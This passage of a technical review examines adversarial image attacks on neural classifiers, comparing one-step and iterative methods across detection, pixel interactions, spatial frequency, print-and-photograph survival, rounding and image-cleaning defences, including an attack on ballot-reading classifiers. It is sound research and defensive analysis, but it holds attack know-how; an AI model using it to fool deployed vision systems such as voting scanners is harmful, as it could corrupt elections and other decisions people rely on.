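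However, the result depends on how the experimenter measures change, because the sign step is the more efficient of the two under an L∞ limit. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the sign-based perturbations had much smaller L∞ sizes than the rest. Their experiment shows that much of BIM's total change falls on pixels that barely affect the label, but not that BIM is a poor attack under the L∞ limit for which Kurakin and colleagues designed it.

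### Where cross-entropy runs out of gradient

Cross-entropy was the fastest loss at reaching the target label, but it is a poor choice for making the network very confident in that label. Let $Z_m$ be the network's score for label $m$, $p_m$ the probability it assigns to that label, and $t$ the target. To lower the target's cross-entropy, the attack moves along

$$-\nabla J_t = \sum_{m \neq t} p_m \big(\nabla Z_t - \nabla Z_m\big).$$

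At the start, the network gives nearly all the probability to the original label $r$, so the sum is close to $\nabla Z_t - \nabla Z_r$, and the attack both raises the target's score and lowers the original label's. The logit attack only raises the target's score, which helps explain why it needed 80 iterations instead of 55.

The gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, because the weights $p_m$ add up to $1 - p_t$. This sum is 0.1 when the network is 90% confident in the target and 0.001 when it is 99.9% confident. The logit attack follows $\nabla Z_t$ unweighted, so it can keep raising the target's score.

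Taking the sign restores each entry to full size, however small it was, but this only postpones the problem because computers store numbers with limited precision. Ozbulak and colleagues give about $10^{-8}$ as the limit for single precision. Once every entry is smaller than that, the computed gradient is zero and so is its sign. In both experiments, the two cross-entropy attacks reached a ceiling on the target's score.

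In an untargeted attack, the fading happens at the other end. The weights then add up to $1 - p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, so the gradient is weakest at the start if the network is confident and right. (Carlini and Wagner also saw tiny cross-entropy gradients near the original image on MNIST, but their attack was targeted, so this formula does not explain them.)

The ceiling could make recovery easier, since a filter has less to undo when the target's score is only slightly ahead. Based on earlier work, Ozbulak and colleagues expect cross-entropy examples to transfer less well and be more vulnerable to blurring, but they did not test this.

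### How well networks recognise each pattern

They tested whether a network can tell attacked images from genuine ones. For each of the four directions, they made 50,000 adversarial images with ResNet-50. They then trained five networks as detectors for each direction, using 47,500 genuine images and their attacked versions, and tested them on 5,000 other images, half of them attacked. The table gives the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

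| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59 | 79 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Cross-entropy sign | 92 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Logit | 94 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Logit margin | 74 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 97 |

The differences are largest for AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the five networks, which detected 94% of the sign-based images but only 30% of those made with plain cross-entropy. ResNet-152 detected at least 94% of every kind. When Ozbulak and colleagues trained it on all four attacks together, it detected 99% of the sign and logit images, 94% of the logit-margin images and 93% of the cross-entropy images, and it correctly identified 99% of genuine images.

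A sign-based perturbation changes flat areas such as sky as strongly as edges, which may make it easy to detect. This doesn't explain the logit attack, which doesn't use signs but was just as easy to detect. The published results also omit the perturbation sizes used in the detection test, so the detectors may have responded to size as well as pattern.

These scores are for detectors trained and tested on the same attacks, with every perturbation computed on the same ResNet-50. With less training data, the results became inconsistent. An earlier study by Carlini and Wagner had judged this kind of detector ineffective, and Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's small images and small samples. But nobody tried to fool the detectors scored here, so a detector that works on larger images could still fail against an adaptive attacker.

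### Pixels that act together

A perturbation's pattern also determines how much the effect of changing one pixel value depends on changes to the others. Suppose changing pixel value $a$ alone raises the loss by 1 and changing $b$ alone raises it by 0.5. If changing both raises it by 2.5, the extra 1 comes from their interaction.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, adapted a definition of interaction from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the loss when the attacker applies only the changes in a set $S$. The interaction $I_{ab}$ is a weighted average, over all sets $S$ of other values, of

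$$v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S).$$

A second-order approximation of the loss makes this much simpler:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ab}$ measures how much the gradient at $a$ changes when the attacker moves $b$. Everything except the term that contains both changes cancels, whatever else is in $S$, and the result is

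$$I_{ab} = \delta_a H_{ab}\, \delta_b.$$

For example, if the loss rises by $2\delta_a + \delta_b + 4\delta_a\delta_b$, then $H_{ab} = 4$. With $\delta_a = \delta_b = 0.5$, the separate effects are 1 and 0.5, and the interaction is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 1$. If $\delta_b$ is −0.5 instead, the interaction is −1 and lowers the loss.

### Interactions after one step and after many

An iterative attack produces stronger interactions because each change alters the gradient that determines the next change. In the two-pixel example, the initial gradient is $(2, 1)$. One step with a multiplier of 0.2 gives $\delta = (0.4, 0.2)$ and an interaction of 0.32.

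If this is split into two steps of 0.1, the first gives $(0.2, 0.1)$, where the gradient has grown to $(2.4, 1.8)$. The second brings the perturbation to $(0.44, 0.28)$, with an interaction of 0.49. The weaker pixel has gained proportionally more because the change to the other pixel increased its gradient.

Part of the increase in interaction comes only from size, since the L2 size grows from 0.45 for the one-step perturbation to 0.52 for the two-step one. Enlarging the one-step perturbation to match would raise its interaction to 0.44. The two-step perturbation's interaction would still be higher, but by much less.

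Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, prove the general result under both ways of matching the attacks, by equal total step size and by equal L2 size. They split the gradient into components $\gamma_i$ along the eigenvectors of $H$, which are patterns of pixel change that each have a single curvature $\lambda_i$. With a total step size of $\beta$, a one-step attack moves by $\beta\gamma_i$ along pattern $i$. An attack with infinitely many tiny steps moves by

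$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda_i} - 1}{\lambda_i}\,\gamma_i,$$

which is further than the one-step attack where the loss curves upwards ($\lambda_i > 0$) and less far where it curves downwards. If we also count the interaction of each value with itself, the sum of all interactions is $\delta^\top H \delta$, or the sum over all patterns of $\lambda_i$ times the squared movement. For equal total step size, the iterative attack adds more where $\lambda_i$ is positive and subtracts less where it is negative. For equal L2 size, the comparison comes down to the average curvature, weighted by squared movement. Repeated steps shift the weight towards patterns with high curvature, so the average cannot fall.

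This argument ignores terms of the loss beyond the second order, replaces a finite number of steps with infinitely many, and leaves out the sign operation and clipping that FGSM and BIM use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tiny sign step approximates a gradient step, but Ozbulak and colleagues measured a twofold difference between the two kinds of step, which makes this doubtful.

The earlier proof by Wang and colleagues allows a finite number of steps but assumes that the entries of $H$ are much smaller than 1. They checked this on three CIFAR-10 networks, after replacing the ReLU units, whose second derivatives are not well defined, with a smooth substitute. The entries were tiny. But the proof drops higher powers of $H$, and each entry of such a power is a sum of thousands of products, so small entries in $H$ do not guarantee that the dropped terms are small.

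Direct measurements support the conclusion better than the proofs do. Wang and colleagues divided ImageNet pictures into a 16 × 16 grid and treated the change in each square as one unit. A square's average interaction with the others depends on how much more it adds to the complete perturbation than it does alone, so they needed only two comparisons per square. At equal perturbation size, the multi-step attack tended to produce stronger interactions than the one-step attack on both networks they tried, and stronger ones than Gaussian noise. They reported this comparison as histograms without averages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

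In a separate measurement, PGD's average interaction was between 0.42 and 0.93 on four networks, compared with 0.10 to 0.27 for an attack designed to transfer better. Both papers use interactions to explain transfer, and neither tests filters. Under the second-order approximation, halving every change halves its separate effect but cuts the interactions to a quarter. Filters might therefore undo iterative perturbations more easily, but this would need to be tested with real filters.

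### Fine and coarse patterns

Spatial frequency describes how quickly a perturbation varies across the image. A gradual change in brightness from one side to the other has a low frequency, while alternating light and dark pixels have a high one. The discrete cosine transform splits a perturbation into wave patterns of different frequencies. Frequency matters for recovery because a blur removes high frequencies and leaves low ones mostly intact.

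*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports an experiment on 200 CIFAR-10 images in which every attack, including FGSM, PGD and CW, changed mainly the middle and high frequencies. In this broad sense, one-step and iterative perturbations looked alike.

The dataset makes a larger difference. According to *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the gradients that PGD follows lean towards high frequencies on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but towards low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny ImageNet. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) suggests that the training data causes this difference. In its experiment, swapping high and low frequencies in the CIFAR-10 training images also swapped the frequencies of the L2 PGD perturbations. These perturbations were measured during adversarial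 training, in which the network learns from attacked images, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary networks.

Frequencies that contain less of a perturbation can also do harm. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested this by keeping either the high or the low frequencies of each perturbation and measuring the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both parts reduced accuracy, and the high frequencies reduced it more. The low frequencies did more damage on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

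A filter that removes fine detail may therefore seem more effective on CIFAR-10 than it would on larger photographs. An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that leading ImageNet defences were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks were, which suggests that the defences relied on perturbations being high-frequency.

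### Similar changes, different behaviour

If attacks that alter images in similar ways also behaved alike, researchers could group them and test a defence against one attack from each group. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) looked for such groups in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and described each perturbation with 12 measures. These included the L2 and L∞ sizes and several image-quality metrics, which take account of features such as structure and blocky distortion.

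On these measures, FGSM, BIM and PGD formed a recognisable group. Puccetti and colleagues then trained a model on one attack's images to predict from the measures whether two published detectors would catch them, and tested it on the other attacks. They scored its predictions with a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On ResNet-50, a model trained on BIM images scored 0.60 on FGSM images, and one trained on FGSM images scored 0.50 on BIM images. On a smaller network, the scores were only 0.12 and 0.004.

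DeepFool and ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, also made very similar changes on the smaller network, but the scores between them were only 0.02 and 0.10. The measures may not capture whatever the detectors respond to.

The detection rates are weak evidence of how one-step and iterative attacks differ, because the attacks had different budgets. On the smaller network, one detector caught 5.7% of FGSM images, 63% of BIM images and 99% of PGD images, but the largest budgets were 0.01, 0.1 and 10 respectively. The second detector caught every PGD image. The prediction model therefore had almost no undetected PGD images to learn from, so PGD's near-zero scores are not evidence that it behaves differently. Even so, the links between the other attacks were weak, and Puccetti and colleagues warned on that basis that leaving almost any attack out of an evaluation could make a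 defence look better than it is.

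## Printed and photographed images: which perturbations survive

Printing a picture and photographing the print slightly changes nearly every pixel value in ways that an attacker does not control. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used this process to test how fragile different perturbations are. They attacked Inception v3 with FGSM, BIM and an iterative method that targets one particular wrong label. The methods that fooled the network most often with digital images were the least successful once the images had been printed and photographed.

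### Accuracy before printing

ImageNet has many classes that closely resemble each other, so an untargeted attack may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes. Their iterative least-likely-class method finds the label $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and then repeats

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_N, y_{LL})\big)\Big\}.$$

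The minus sign makes each step lower the loss for the chosen label, so the classifier might label an image of a dog as an aeroplane. The step size and number of steps are the same as for BIM.

Kurakin and colleagues ran all three attacks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about the same until $\varepsilon = 32$ and fell slowly to almost zero at 128, where people can no longer recognise the picture. BIM did better than FGSM below $\varepsilon = 48$ but did not improve at larger budgets. The least-likely-class method made the network mislabel most images even when $\varepsilon$ was fairly small. For the printing tests, they kept to budgets of 16 or less, where the perturbations look like faint noise if people notice them at all.

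### The photograph experiment

The researchers printed clean and attacked pictures side by side on an ordinary office printer at 600 dots per inch, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. Software used the codes to straighten each photo and cut out the pictures. If it could not read a code, it discarded the whole photo. This usually removed 3% to 6% of the images, and never more than 10%.

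Kurakin and colleagues used two sets of 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. One set was random. The other represented an attacker who can choose which picture to show, so they selected in advance only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, with at least 80% confidence in its answer and with the correct label outside its top five. The table gives the results at $\varepsilon = 16$. The destruction rate is, as before, the share of fooled images that regain their correct label.

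| Attack | Accuracy before printing, random | Accuracy after photo, random | Destruction rate, random | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Before printing, the least-likely-class method left the network with 1% accuracy and FGSM left it with 36%. After the photograph the order was reversed, and it was FGSM that did the most damage. FGSM's accuracy figure hardly moved because the photograph corrected some labels and spoiled about as many others. (On clean images in the same sample, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.8%.)

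The random-image rates rest on only about 50 to 70 fooled images per attack, and each condition had its own sample. That makes each rate uncertain by some 5 to 7 percentage points, but the gaps of 28 and 32 points are far too large to be chance. The same order also appears at every smaller budget:

| Attack and images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
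| BIM, random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| FGSM, prefiltered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| BIM, prefiltered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, prefiltered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Increasing the FGSM budget barely changed the network's accuracy on the digital images, which for the random samples was 35.3% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 36.3% at $\varepsilon = 16$. But the destruction rate fell from 61.1% to 12.5%, so the larger budget mainly helped the errors survive printing and photographing. The least-likely-class method at $\varepsilon = 4$ had almost no effect after photographing, as the network correctly labelled 75.8% of the photographed attacks and 76.8% of the photographed clean images.

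Recovery looks easier if the correct label only has to return to the network's top five predictions. By that standard, the destruction rates for random images at $\varepsilon = 16$ were 40.0% for FGSM, 69.4% for BIM and 85.1% for the least-likely-class method.

Kurakin and colleagues also showed some prints to a phone app that ran a different classifier, and the app mislabelled them, but they give no success rate. The conditions favoured the attacker throughout. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that such prints seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle.

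### Why confident mistakes were more fragile

Prefiltering keeps only the attacks that worked best on the computer, yet it helped the attacker only with FGSM, where it lowered the destruction rate at all four budgets. For both iterative methods, it raised the destruction rate at all four budgets. With BIM at $\varepsilon = 16$, the network got 60% of the prefiltered pictures right after they were photographed, compared with 49% of randomly chosen ones, so an attacker would have done better with the random pictures.

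Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through subtle "co-adaptations" between pixel values, which the photograph then disturbs. This fits how the attacks work, since FGSM takes only one step and cannot adjust its perturbation afterwards. If the network is nevertheless very confident in the wrong label, the image was probably easy to attack, and a slightly different perturbation would have worked too. BIM can reach the same confidence on a harder image by repeatedly correcting its perturbation for exact pixel values that the camera will not reproduce. Selecting for high confidence therefore picks out vulnerable images with FGSM and finely tuned perturbations with BIM.

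The results for clean images give this some support. All the prefiltered clean images had correct labels before printing, but at $\varepsilon = 16$ the network recognised only 81.8% of those chosen for FGSM after they were printed and photographed, compared with 93.3% of those chosen for BIM. So the filter selected images with less secure labels when the attack was FGSM. The prefiltered column therefore compares different pictures as well as different attacks, and some of the gap between 5.1% and 60.0% must come from the pictures.

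### Brightness, blur, noise and compression

Photographing an image changes it in many ways at once. To see which changes matter, Kurakin and colleagues attacked a fixed set of 1,000 images with $\varepsilon = 16$ and applied simple transformations to them on a computer.

Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect, with destruction rates below 5% for FGSM and BIM and below 20% for the least-likely-class method. This makes sense because extra brightness adds the same amount to every value, so the perturbation stays the same except where a value hits 0 or 255. Changing the contrast scales the perturbation but keeps its pattern.

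Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression were more destructive, with destruction rates of up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods, but none of the three recovered every image. Like blur, JPEG mainly affects fine detail, which it stores less exactly to save space.

FGSM was again the most robust attack, and the least-likely-class method was the least robust. This result is better evidence for the ranking than the prefiltered photographs are, because all three attacks started from the same 1,000 images here.

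### Is it the size or the pattern?

According to Kurakin and colleagues, photographing an image is more likely to destroy iterative perturbations than one-step ones because iterative perturbations are more subtle. "Subtle" could mean that the changes depend more closely on one another, or simply that they are smaller. The experiment matched the attacks by $\varepsilon$, but BIM's perturbations could still have a smaller L2 size than FGSM's, and Kurakin and colleagues did not report the L2 sizes.

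The earlier estimate that BIM perturbations at $\varepsilon = 16$ have an L2 size between 2,320 and 8,290 still allows a rough comparison with FGSM. FGSM perturbations have an L2 size of about 2,070 at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 4,140 at $\varepsilon = 8$, and their destruction rates on random images were 46.7% and 33.3%. BIM's rate of 40.4% is between these two. If BIM's perturbations were towards the lower end of the estimate, size alone could explain why they were easier to undo than FGSM's at $\varepsilon = 16$.

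For the prefiltered images, perturbation size alone doesn't seem to explain the destruction rates. FGSM at $\varepsilon = 4$ had a rate of 32.4%, while BIM at $\varepsilon = 16$ had 60.0%, although BIM's perturbations should have been at least as large. The two samples contained different pictures, which weakens this comparison. Size also doesn't easily explain the result for the least-likely-class method, which used the same budget, step size and number of steps as BIM but had a destruction rate of 72.2% on random images. The chosen label probably matters here.

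*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) measured the L2 sizes of attacks on Inception v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images. It tried several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. On the 0-to-1 scale, the mean L2 size was 9.18 for FGSM and 4.90 for the iterative version. This shows that an iterative attack can succeed with about half the budget, but not how BIM's small steps affect the L2 size when the budgets are equal. A size of 4.90 corresponds to a budget of roughly 0.01, and the published step size was 0.08. With steps that large, clipping would put nearly every value at the limit each time, just as FGSM does.

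To separate the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its pattern, someone would have to attack the same images with both methods, scale the perturbations to the same L2 size and photograph the resulting images.

### Later tests on paper

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the photograph experiment on a much smaller scale. They printed six ImageNet pictures on a colour laser printer, photographed them with an iPhone 13 Pro and classified them with ResNet-50. The model got five of the six clean pictures right both before and after printing. The table shows how many attacked pictures the model got right. PGD took 12 steps of size 1.

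| Budget | FGSM, before printing | FGSM, after photo | PGD, before printing | PGD, after photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 16 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

After the images were photographed, the two attacks were about equally effective, which does not clearly reproduce the 2016 ranking. The exception is $\varepsilon = 16$, where photographing raised the number of correct labels from zero to two under PGD and left it unchanged under FGSM. With only six pictures, each label accounts for 17 percentage points, so this test can neither confirm nor overturn the earlier one.

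The more important result came from letting the attack take account of the printer. Xu and colleagues printed and photographed the attacked pictures at every step and computed the loss on the photograph. Nobody can differentiate through a printer and a phone, so for the gradient they treated the difference between the photograph and the digital image as a constant $C$:

$$f(d(x+\delta)) = f(x + \delta + C),$$

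where $d$ stands for printing, photographing and cropping. This assumes that making a pixel brighter in the file also makes it brighter in the photo, which is enough for attacks that use only the sign of the gradient.

With this change, ResNet-50 labelled none of the photographs correctly under PGD at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, or under FGSM at 16. An iterative attack can therefore survive being printed and photographed. The perturbations were now tuned to the photographs and worked less well on the original files, where ResNet-50 labelled three of the six images correctly under PGD at each of those budgets. Iterative attacks seem to adapt to the images used during the search and to weaken when the classifier is later given different ones.

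*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied attacks on voting machines, using six classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. The attack, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, altered 500 images of blank bubbles to try to make the classifiers read them as votes. Several classifiers were so confident that the cross-entropy gradient could be exactly zero, so the attack used the difference between the raw scores instead. The researchers printed the altered images on a black-and-white laser printer, scanned them, and passed the scans through a denoising network that they had not accounted for in the attack.

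At $\varepsilon = 16$, all six classifiers mistook every blank bubble for a vote before printing. After printing, scanning and denoising, accuracy was

- 100% for SimpleCNN and VGG-16,
- 96.2% for ResNet-20,
- 84.4% for Twins,
- 13.6% for CaiT,
- 0% for a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier.

The attack and the perturbation budget were the same each time, so recovery can depend as much on the classifier as on the perturbation. How well a classifier resisted the attack before printing was a poor predictor of recovery, since Twins had been among the easiest to fool and CaiT among the hardest. The researchers did not print any one-step attacks or measure how much of the recovery came from printing and how much from the denoiser.

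High recovery rates may not be enough in an election. *Busting the Paper Ballot* gives the example of a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters make no choice. The trailing candidate wins by half a point if every ballot carries the attack, the attack succeeds on 10% of them, and 30% of the voters whose ballots then seem to have two votes submit them anyway.

### What saving an image can erase

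Saving an adversarial image to a file can erase its perturbation, even before printing. Common image files store pixel values as whole numbers, while many attacks compute fractional values. If an attack raises a value from 120 to 120.3, rounding returns it to 120. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that this rounding can make the attacked classifier correct again.

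The attacked images in the 2016 photograph experiment lost nothing to rounding when saved, because the budgets and steps were whole numbers. Rounding is more likely to weaken an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation. If each of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 image changed by just under half a level, the L2 size would be about 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, and rounding would still erase the whole perturbation. The mean sizes reported earlier for ImageNet were 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for CW. Spread evenly, these would change each value by only 0.45 and 0.16 of a level, respectively. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the larger changes survive.

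In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner say that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but that they could not ignore it for their own attack. They round the finished image and, if this weakens the attack, try to restore it by changing one pixel value at a time. The success rates they report are for the rounded images.

*DMS* (2024) tested attacked ImageNet pictures without such a repair. The table shows the share that still fooled Inception v3 after each of three ways of converting the values to whole numbers.

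| Attack | Nearest whole number | Always down | Always up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 86.2% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| PGD | 96.1% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| CW | 24.6% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

Rounding to the nearest whole number undid three quarters of the CW attacks. Rounding every value down or every value up undid far fewer, although it moves the values further on average. This is probably because rounding in one direction enlarges part of the perturbation. Rounding down removes a change of +0.3 but turns a change of −0.3 into −1, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number removes both.

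The losses also vary with the network and the dataset. CW kept 33.7% of its successes on VGG-16 with ImageNet pictures and 73.7% on the same type of network with CIFAR-100.

An attacker can avoid most of this damage by choosing which way to round each value. *DMS* proposes rounding up if the value's gradient is positive and down if it is negative, so that rounding itself raises the model's loss. With this rule alone, 96.3% of the CW images still fooled Inception v3, and the success rates of BIM and PGD did not fall. In effect, the rule adds a small sign step to the finished perturbation, which makes it larger.

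Zhang and colleagues found a way to keep the perturbation small as well. They tested an attack that reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it towards the original image. With 20 steps on Inception v3, rounding only at the end gave a mean L2 size of 1.44. Rounding after every step, so that later steps could compensate, reduced it to 0.41, and adjusting each step's length to allow for the rounding reduced it to 0.35. The attack fooled the network on every image in all three cases. Since no stored value can change by less than one level, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.35 can change at most about 8,000 values, or 3% of the image.

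## Five image-cleaning defences against nine attacks

Printing and photographing an image undoes some perturbations by accident, and a defender can undo some deliberately by processing every image before classification in a way that disturbs the perturbation more than the picture. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) tested five such defences against nine attacks on ImageNet classifiers. On Inception v3, all five restored the correct label far more often after a standard iterative attack than after FGSM, although the iterative attack had the larger budget. But two iterative attacks that randomly resize the image while computing the perturbation defeated three of the defences almost completely.

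### How each defence changes the image

JPEG compression uses the discrete cosine transform to break small blocks of the image into wave patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. This rounding often removes weak high-frequency perturbations.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced random resizing and padding. The defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. It picks a new combination of size and position each time, from 12,528 possibilities. The classifiers can handle the larger images because they average their features over the whole picture before the final layer.

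Guo and colleagues proposed quilting and total-variation minimisation. Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs that resemble the original patches. Total-variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and looks for a smooth image that fits them, with little difference between neighbouring pixels (low total variation).

Pixel deflection, by Prakash and colleagues, replaces some pixels with nearby ones, mainly in parts of the image that matter less to the classifier. It then smooths the result with wavelet denoising.

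Mustafa and colleagues' own defence starts with wavelet denoising too. A wavelet transform describes an image by coefficients, each giving the strength of a small pattern at one place and scale. Photographs have a few large coefficients and many close to zero, so the small ones are more likely to be noise. The defence shrinks each coefficient $c$ towards zero by a threshold $t$:

$$D(c, t) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c| - t,\; 0).$$

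With $t = 3$, a coefficient of 10 becomes 7, −5 becomes −2, and 2 becomes 0. A super-resolution network, trained to enlarge photographs and fill in plausible detail, then doubles the image's width and height.

Mustafa and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers for any of the defences. This may have put quilting and total-variation minimisation at a disadvantage, since *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) reports that Guo and colleagues' transformations work particularly well when the network is trained on transformed images.

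### Accuracy after cleaning

For each of three classifiers, Mustafa and colleagues chose 5,000 ImageNet images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean. The attacks did not take the defences into account. All were untargeted, because the researchers considered targeted attacks easier to undo. FGSM had perturbation limits of 2, 5 and 10, and the iterative attacks had a limit of 16. I-FGSM is another name for BIM. MI-FGSM adds momentum to it, DI2-FGSM adds random changes to the input, and MDI2-FGSM adds both. The table shows the percentage of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly.

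| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Resizing and padding | Quilting and total variation | Pixel deflection | Wavelets and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 94.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 28.7 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 87.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 30.5 | 48.8 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 79.7 |
| I-FGSM | 11.4 | 77.5 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
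| DeepFool | 0.4 | 81.2 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 96.1 |
| CW | 0.8 | 80.5 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 1.7 | 69.4 | 89.5 | 84.5 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| DI2-FGSM | 1.4 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 67.9 |
| MDI2-FGSM | 0.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 21.9 | 31.7 |

Mustafa and colleagues call these figures destruction rates, but they are accuracy after defence. If $A_0$ is the accuracy without a defence and $A_d$ the accuracy with it, the share of fooled images that the defence recovered is

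$$\frac{A_d - A_0}{100 - A_0},$$

assuming that it spoiled no image that was already correct. For resizing and padding, this gives $22.7/69.5 \approx 33\%$ for FGSM at $\varepsilon = 10$ and $79.2/88.6 \approx 89\%$ for I-FGSM. The next table does the same for all five defences. For the other five attacks, the correction changes the figures by less than 2 points.

| Attack | JPEG | Resizing and padding | Quilting and total variation | Pixel deflection | Wavelets and super-resolution |
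|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 45% | 55% | 56% | 58% | 92% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 36% | 40% | 47% | 53% | 83% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 26% | 33% | 35% | 41% | 71% |
| I-FGSM | 75% | 89% | 84% | 90% | 96% |

The true rates may be a little higher, because every defence spoils some images, but this can't explain the difference for resizing and padding. Even if the defence had spoiled all the images that FGSM left correctly labelled, it would have recovered at most $53.2/69.5 \approx 77\%$ of the others.

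The difference doesn't arise because the attacks fooled the classifier on different pictures, either. I-FGSM also succeeded on pictures that FGSM failed on, and these might be easier to recover because their correct labels are harder to change. But only 9.4% of all pictures still had a wrong label after I-FGSM and resizing. Even if all of those were among the 69.5% that FGSM had succeeded on, the classifier would have labelled at least 86% of that group correctly.

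The gap also appeared on the other two classifiers. With resizing and padding, the recovered share on ResNet-50 was at least 45% for FGSM at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 88% for I-FGSM. On Inception-ResNet v2, it was at least 5% for FGSM at the same $\varepsilon$ and 84% for I-FGSM. Super-resolution with wavelet denoising gave the highest accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations of attack and classifier. The exception was FGSM at $\varepsilon = 10$ on ResNet-50, where pixel deflection scored 66.8% and super-resolution 64.9%.

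As in the photograph experiment, a larger FGSM budget hardly changed the accuracy without a defence but made recovery harder. However, size alone probably doesn't explain why I-FGSM is easier to undo. An FGSM perturbation at $\varepsilon = 2$ has an L2 size of about 1,040 on a 299 × 299 image. If I-FGSM took 20 steps of size 1, its perturbations should have had an L2 size of at least about 2,320, yet resizing and padding recovered 89% of the I-FGSM images and only 55% of the FGSM ones. This comparison is tentative because the published settings do not include the number or size of the steps.

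*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) also found that JPEG works well against iterative attacks that don't take it into account. After JPEG compression, ResNet-50 classified 97% to 99% of the attacked images correctly. The images came from Imagenette, a set of only ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, which probably explains why accuracy was higher than in the 2019 comparison. When the attack took JPEG into account, accuracy fell to between 17% and 28%.

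### Iterative attacks that survived cleaning

Perturbations made in repeated steps can still be hard to undo. Every defence except JPEG undid MI-FGSM, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, about as well as I-FGSM. DI2-FGSM had the same perturbation limit of 16, but Inception v3 correctly labelled only 7.0% of its images after resizing and padding.

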